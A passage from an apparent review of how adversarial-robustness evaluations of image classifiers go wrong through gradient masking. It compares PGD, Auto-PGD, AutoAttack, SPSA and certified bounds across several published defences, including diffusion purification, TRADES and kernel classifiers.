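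With the better loss for each defence, Auto-PGD came within two points of the corrected attack, or beat it, on four of the seven defences. The choice of loss mattered a great deal, and neither loss was reliable. Cross-entropy left 99% of the images correctly classified under defensive distillation, and DLR left 68% for the detector. On the three defences with noisy, random or non-differentiable steps, even the better loss left 12–51% of the images correctly classified, compared with 0–9% for the corrected attack. Standard attacks are therefore least reliable against defences that interfere with gradients.

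Sampling error can't explain drops of 32 to 94 points, even with a sample of only 100 images. A more important limitation is that the researchers mostly chose defences already known to have faulty evaluations, and set the thresholds of two indicators using the same models. The results show that the indicators can detect known faults, but not how often they would miss a new one. As controls, the team ran PGD on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy was 0% and 48%, and neither triggered a warning.

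### Warnings from an unlimited budget

Pintor and colleagues then tested six further published models with Auto-PGD. All six triggered the unlimited-budget warning and none of the others:

| Model | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy / DLR | Unlimited attacks that failed, cross-entropy / DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 90% / 90% | 10 of 10 / 10 of 10 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59% / 55% | 4 of 10 / 3 of 10 |
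| Sehwag and colleagues | 62% / 57% | 4 of 10 / 4 of 10 |
| Wu and colleagues | 62% / 59% | 4 of 10 / 3 of 10 |
| Ding and colleagues | 47% / 49% | 2 of 10 / 2 of 10 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 64% / 65% | 4 of 10 / 5 of 10 |

The researchers call all six evaluations unreliable, which goes too far if they mean that the robust accuracies are wrong. A failed unlimited attack shows that the search got stuck somewhere in the whole space of images, but the search at 8/255 covers only a tiny region around the original image, where the loss may behave quite differently.

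Gomes ran PGD with no limit on perturbation size against three of the models, the networks from the Carmon, Sehwag and Wu papers, and accuracy fell to 0% on all three. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, the same networks kept 54.5–57.0% accuracy. The warnings may therefore have come from how Auto-PGD behaves without a limit, since it normally uses the limit to set its first step size.

The Stutz model deserves more suspicion. All 20 unlimited attacks on it failed, and its apparent robust accuracy of 90% is far above the best on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. These results are a reason to design a better attack, but only running it could show how much of the 90% is real.

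### What the usual checks can miss

Most researchers use simpler checks based on what should happen if the gradients are sound. Boenisch and colleagues list seven, including that attacks with many steps should beat single-step attacks and that white-box attacks should beat black-box ones. The table illustrates such checks with results that Gomes collected. It gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, apparently for about 200 images or fewer, so differences of a few points mean little. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates the slope of the loss from small random changes to the image.

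| Network | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unlimited | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.0% | 33.0% | 0% | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Training with clipped gradients | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |

Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are variants of adversarial training. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for roughly 30% more of the images than PGD did, but several of the checks gave little sign of this:

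- **More steps and restarts.** A large drop in accuracy shows that the shorter attack was too weak. If accuracy stays the same, the search may have converged on the best perturbation, or it may be repeating the same failure.
- **A larger ε.** Accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach zero. On Feature Scatter it did reach zero without a limit, so the unlimited test alone would have cleared the network. The warning sign was that doubling the budget cost it only 6 points, compared with 26 for the Carmon network.
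- **Gradient-free attacks.** If one of these clearly beats PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. But many of them are weak. SPSA did about as well as PGD on Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, and much worse than PGD on the network trained with clipped gradients, where AutoAttack succeeded on every image.
- **Transfer attacks.** A perturbation from another model shouldn't work better than one computed on the target. In the small network of Lee and Chandrakasan, it did, leaving 13.2% accuracy against 14.0% for the white-box attack. A failed transfer attack proves little, because it may only mean that the other model was too different. Against the JPEG defence, transferred perturbations left at least 51% of the images correctly classified, although the corrected attack left 1%.

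Gomes also proposed measuring masking directly, by comparing the directions of FGSM and PGD perturbations. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.65–0.77 for most of the published defences, but only 0.48 for Feature Scatter and 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation, the two suspicious defences. The measure takes little compute. However, an ordinary network, which PGD broke completely, scored 0.06, about the same as the network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255. A low score therefore shows that a single gradient step is unreliable, but a stronger attack may still succeed.

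### Overstated robustness since 2021

Privacy training can mask gradients by accident. Differentially private training limits how much each training example can influence the network by clipping the example's gradient and adding noise. An earlier study found that some privately trained MNIST networks resisted PGD and concluded that private training could improve robustness. Boenisch and colleagues reproduced the effect at ε = 0.3. With strong noise and a loose clipping limit, PGD's success rate levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%. They attribute this plateau to gradient masking, and it didn't appear in a second architecture trained with the same settings. Overall, they found private networks tended to be easier to attack than ordinary ones.

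Diffusion-based purification tries to remove the perturbation before classifying an image. It adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise over many steps. An attacker has to compute gradients back through all those steps. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier evaluations had computed these gradients incorrectly, and that the apparent robustness collapsed once they corrected them. A second group, which developed a testing framework called DiffHammer, independently reached the same conclusion.

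The earlier evaluations had also purified each image only once. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier in 20% of random draws. A test with one draw per image would count the attack as a failure 80% of the time. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, if the draws are independent. A majority vote over many draws would stop this attack, because most draws still give the right answer. According to Talluri, however, the corrected attacks defeated majority voting too, so they must have fooled the classifier in most draws.

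Even adversarial training can mask gradients. According to Talluri, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES does so for some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight β. Researchers often treat TRADES as a safe choice, and Bartoldson and colleagues based their scaling law on it. They tested their best network with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, so the finding is a reason to check the training settings rather than to dismiss the result.

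Talluri describes another form of masking called imbalanced gradients. The gradient of one of the margin's two logits can be so much larger than the other's that it almost entirely determines the attack's direction. If moving in that direction soon stops helping, the search may stop before it begins to raise the rival class's logit. An attack that handles the two logits separately reportedly outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

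Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found gradient masking outside neural networks. A kernel classifier scores a new input by its similarity to the training examples. To save computation, some versions approximate the similarity with a sum of waves with random frequencies. For the Laplacian kernel, a common choice, a few of these frequencies are extremely high. A wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 can have a slope of 10 while barely changing the score. The gradient then follows these small, rapid waves instead of the score's overall slope.

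These classifiers kept high accuracy under white-box attacks even at very large budgets, but SPSA reduced it substantially. Yadav and colleagues therefore warn against accepting the white-box figures. SPSA measures differences over a short distance, which presumably averages out the finest ripples.

On their other kernel classifiers, Yadav and colleagues found that SPSA was weaker than PGD, which they took as confirmation that nothing was masking the gradients. For one Laplacian classifier on Fashion-MNIST at 12/255, accuracy was 69.8% under SPSA and 51.7% under PGD. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because SPSA used only 16 random samples for most of its gradient estimates, over distances of at most 0.001, so a large flat region would defeat both attacks. Han and Rubinstein's toy classifiers became hard to attack for this reason when each training point's influence was narrow, and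 Yadav and colleagues also measured higher robustness for narrower kernels. Their main claim, that kernel classifiers are naturally more robust than neural networks, would be better supported if it also held under an attack that takes large steps without using gradients.

### Defences that keep their robustness

Re-evaluations tend to focus on suspicious defences, so the share that they break says little about defences in general. Most of the published networks that AutoAttack tested lost no more than 10 points of their reported robust accuracy. The controls in these studies also held up well. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected PGD for near-zero losses, non-differentiable components and slow progress, and applied it to networks trained in different ways. At 4/255 in ℓ∞, their results were:

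| Training | Original PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 65.58% | 64.82% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 12.80% | 12.79% |
| Limit on each layer's largest singular value | 7.50% | 2.25% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 1.85% | 0.63% |

Correcting the attack lowered the measured robustness of adversarial training by less than a point, but cut that of the limit on singular values by more than two-thirds. A small gradient doesn't prove masking, because the gradient penalty is designed to make gradients small and the corrections barely changed its modest robustness.

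Comparison with proofs gives better evidence, because it shows how many adversarial examples an attack could still be missing. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked four networks that other researchers had trained to be provably robust, for which exact solvers had supplied certified accuracies:

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Certified | Original PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.40% | 54.96% | 54.09% |
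| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% |

On the last network, all but 0.46% of the test images either have a certificate or are misclassified under the corrected attack. So for nearly every image on which the attack failed, no adversarial example existed within the budget. The solver's result for the first network is exact, which shows that even the corrected attack missed adversarial examples for 1.69% of the digits. These networks were trained to make proofs easy, and attacks may miss more on networks for which nobody can compute a certificate.

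For those networks, the evidence of robustness is still only that attacks have failed, and no finite number of failed attacks can prove it. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can reveal known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none. Proofs of robustness also depend on software, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established network verifiers. A defender can make a claim of robustness more credible by publishing the model and code so that others can design attacks for it.
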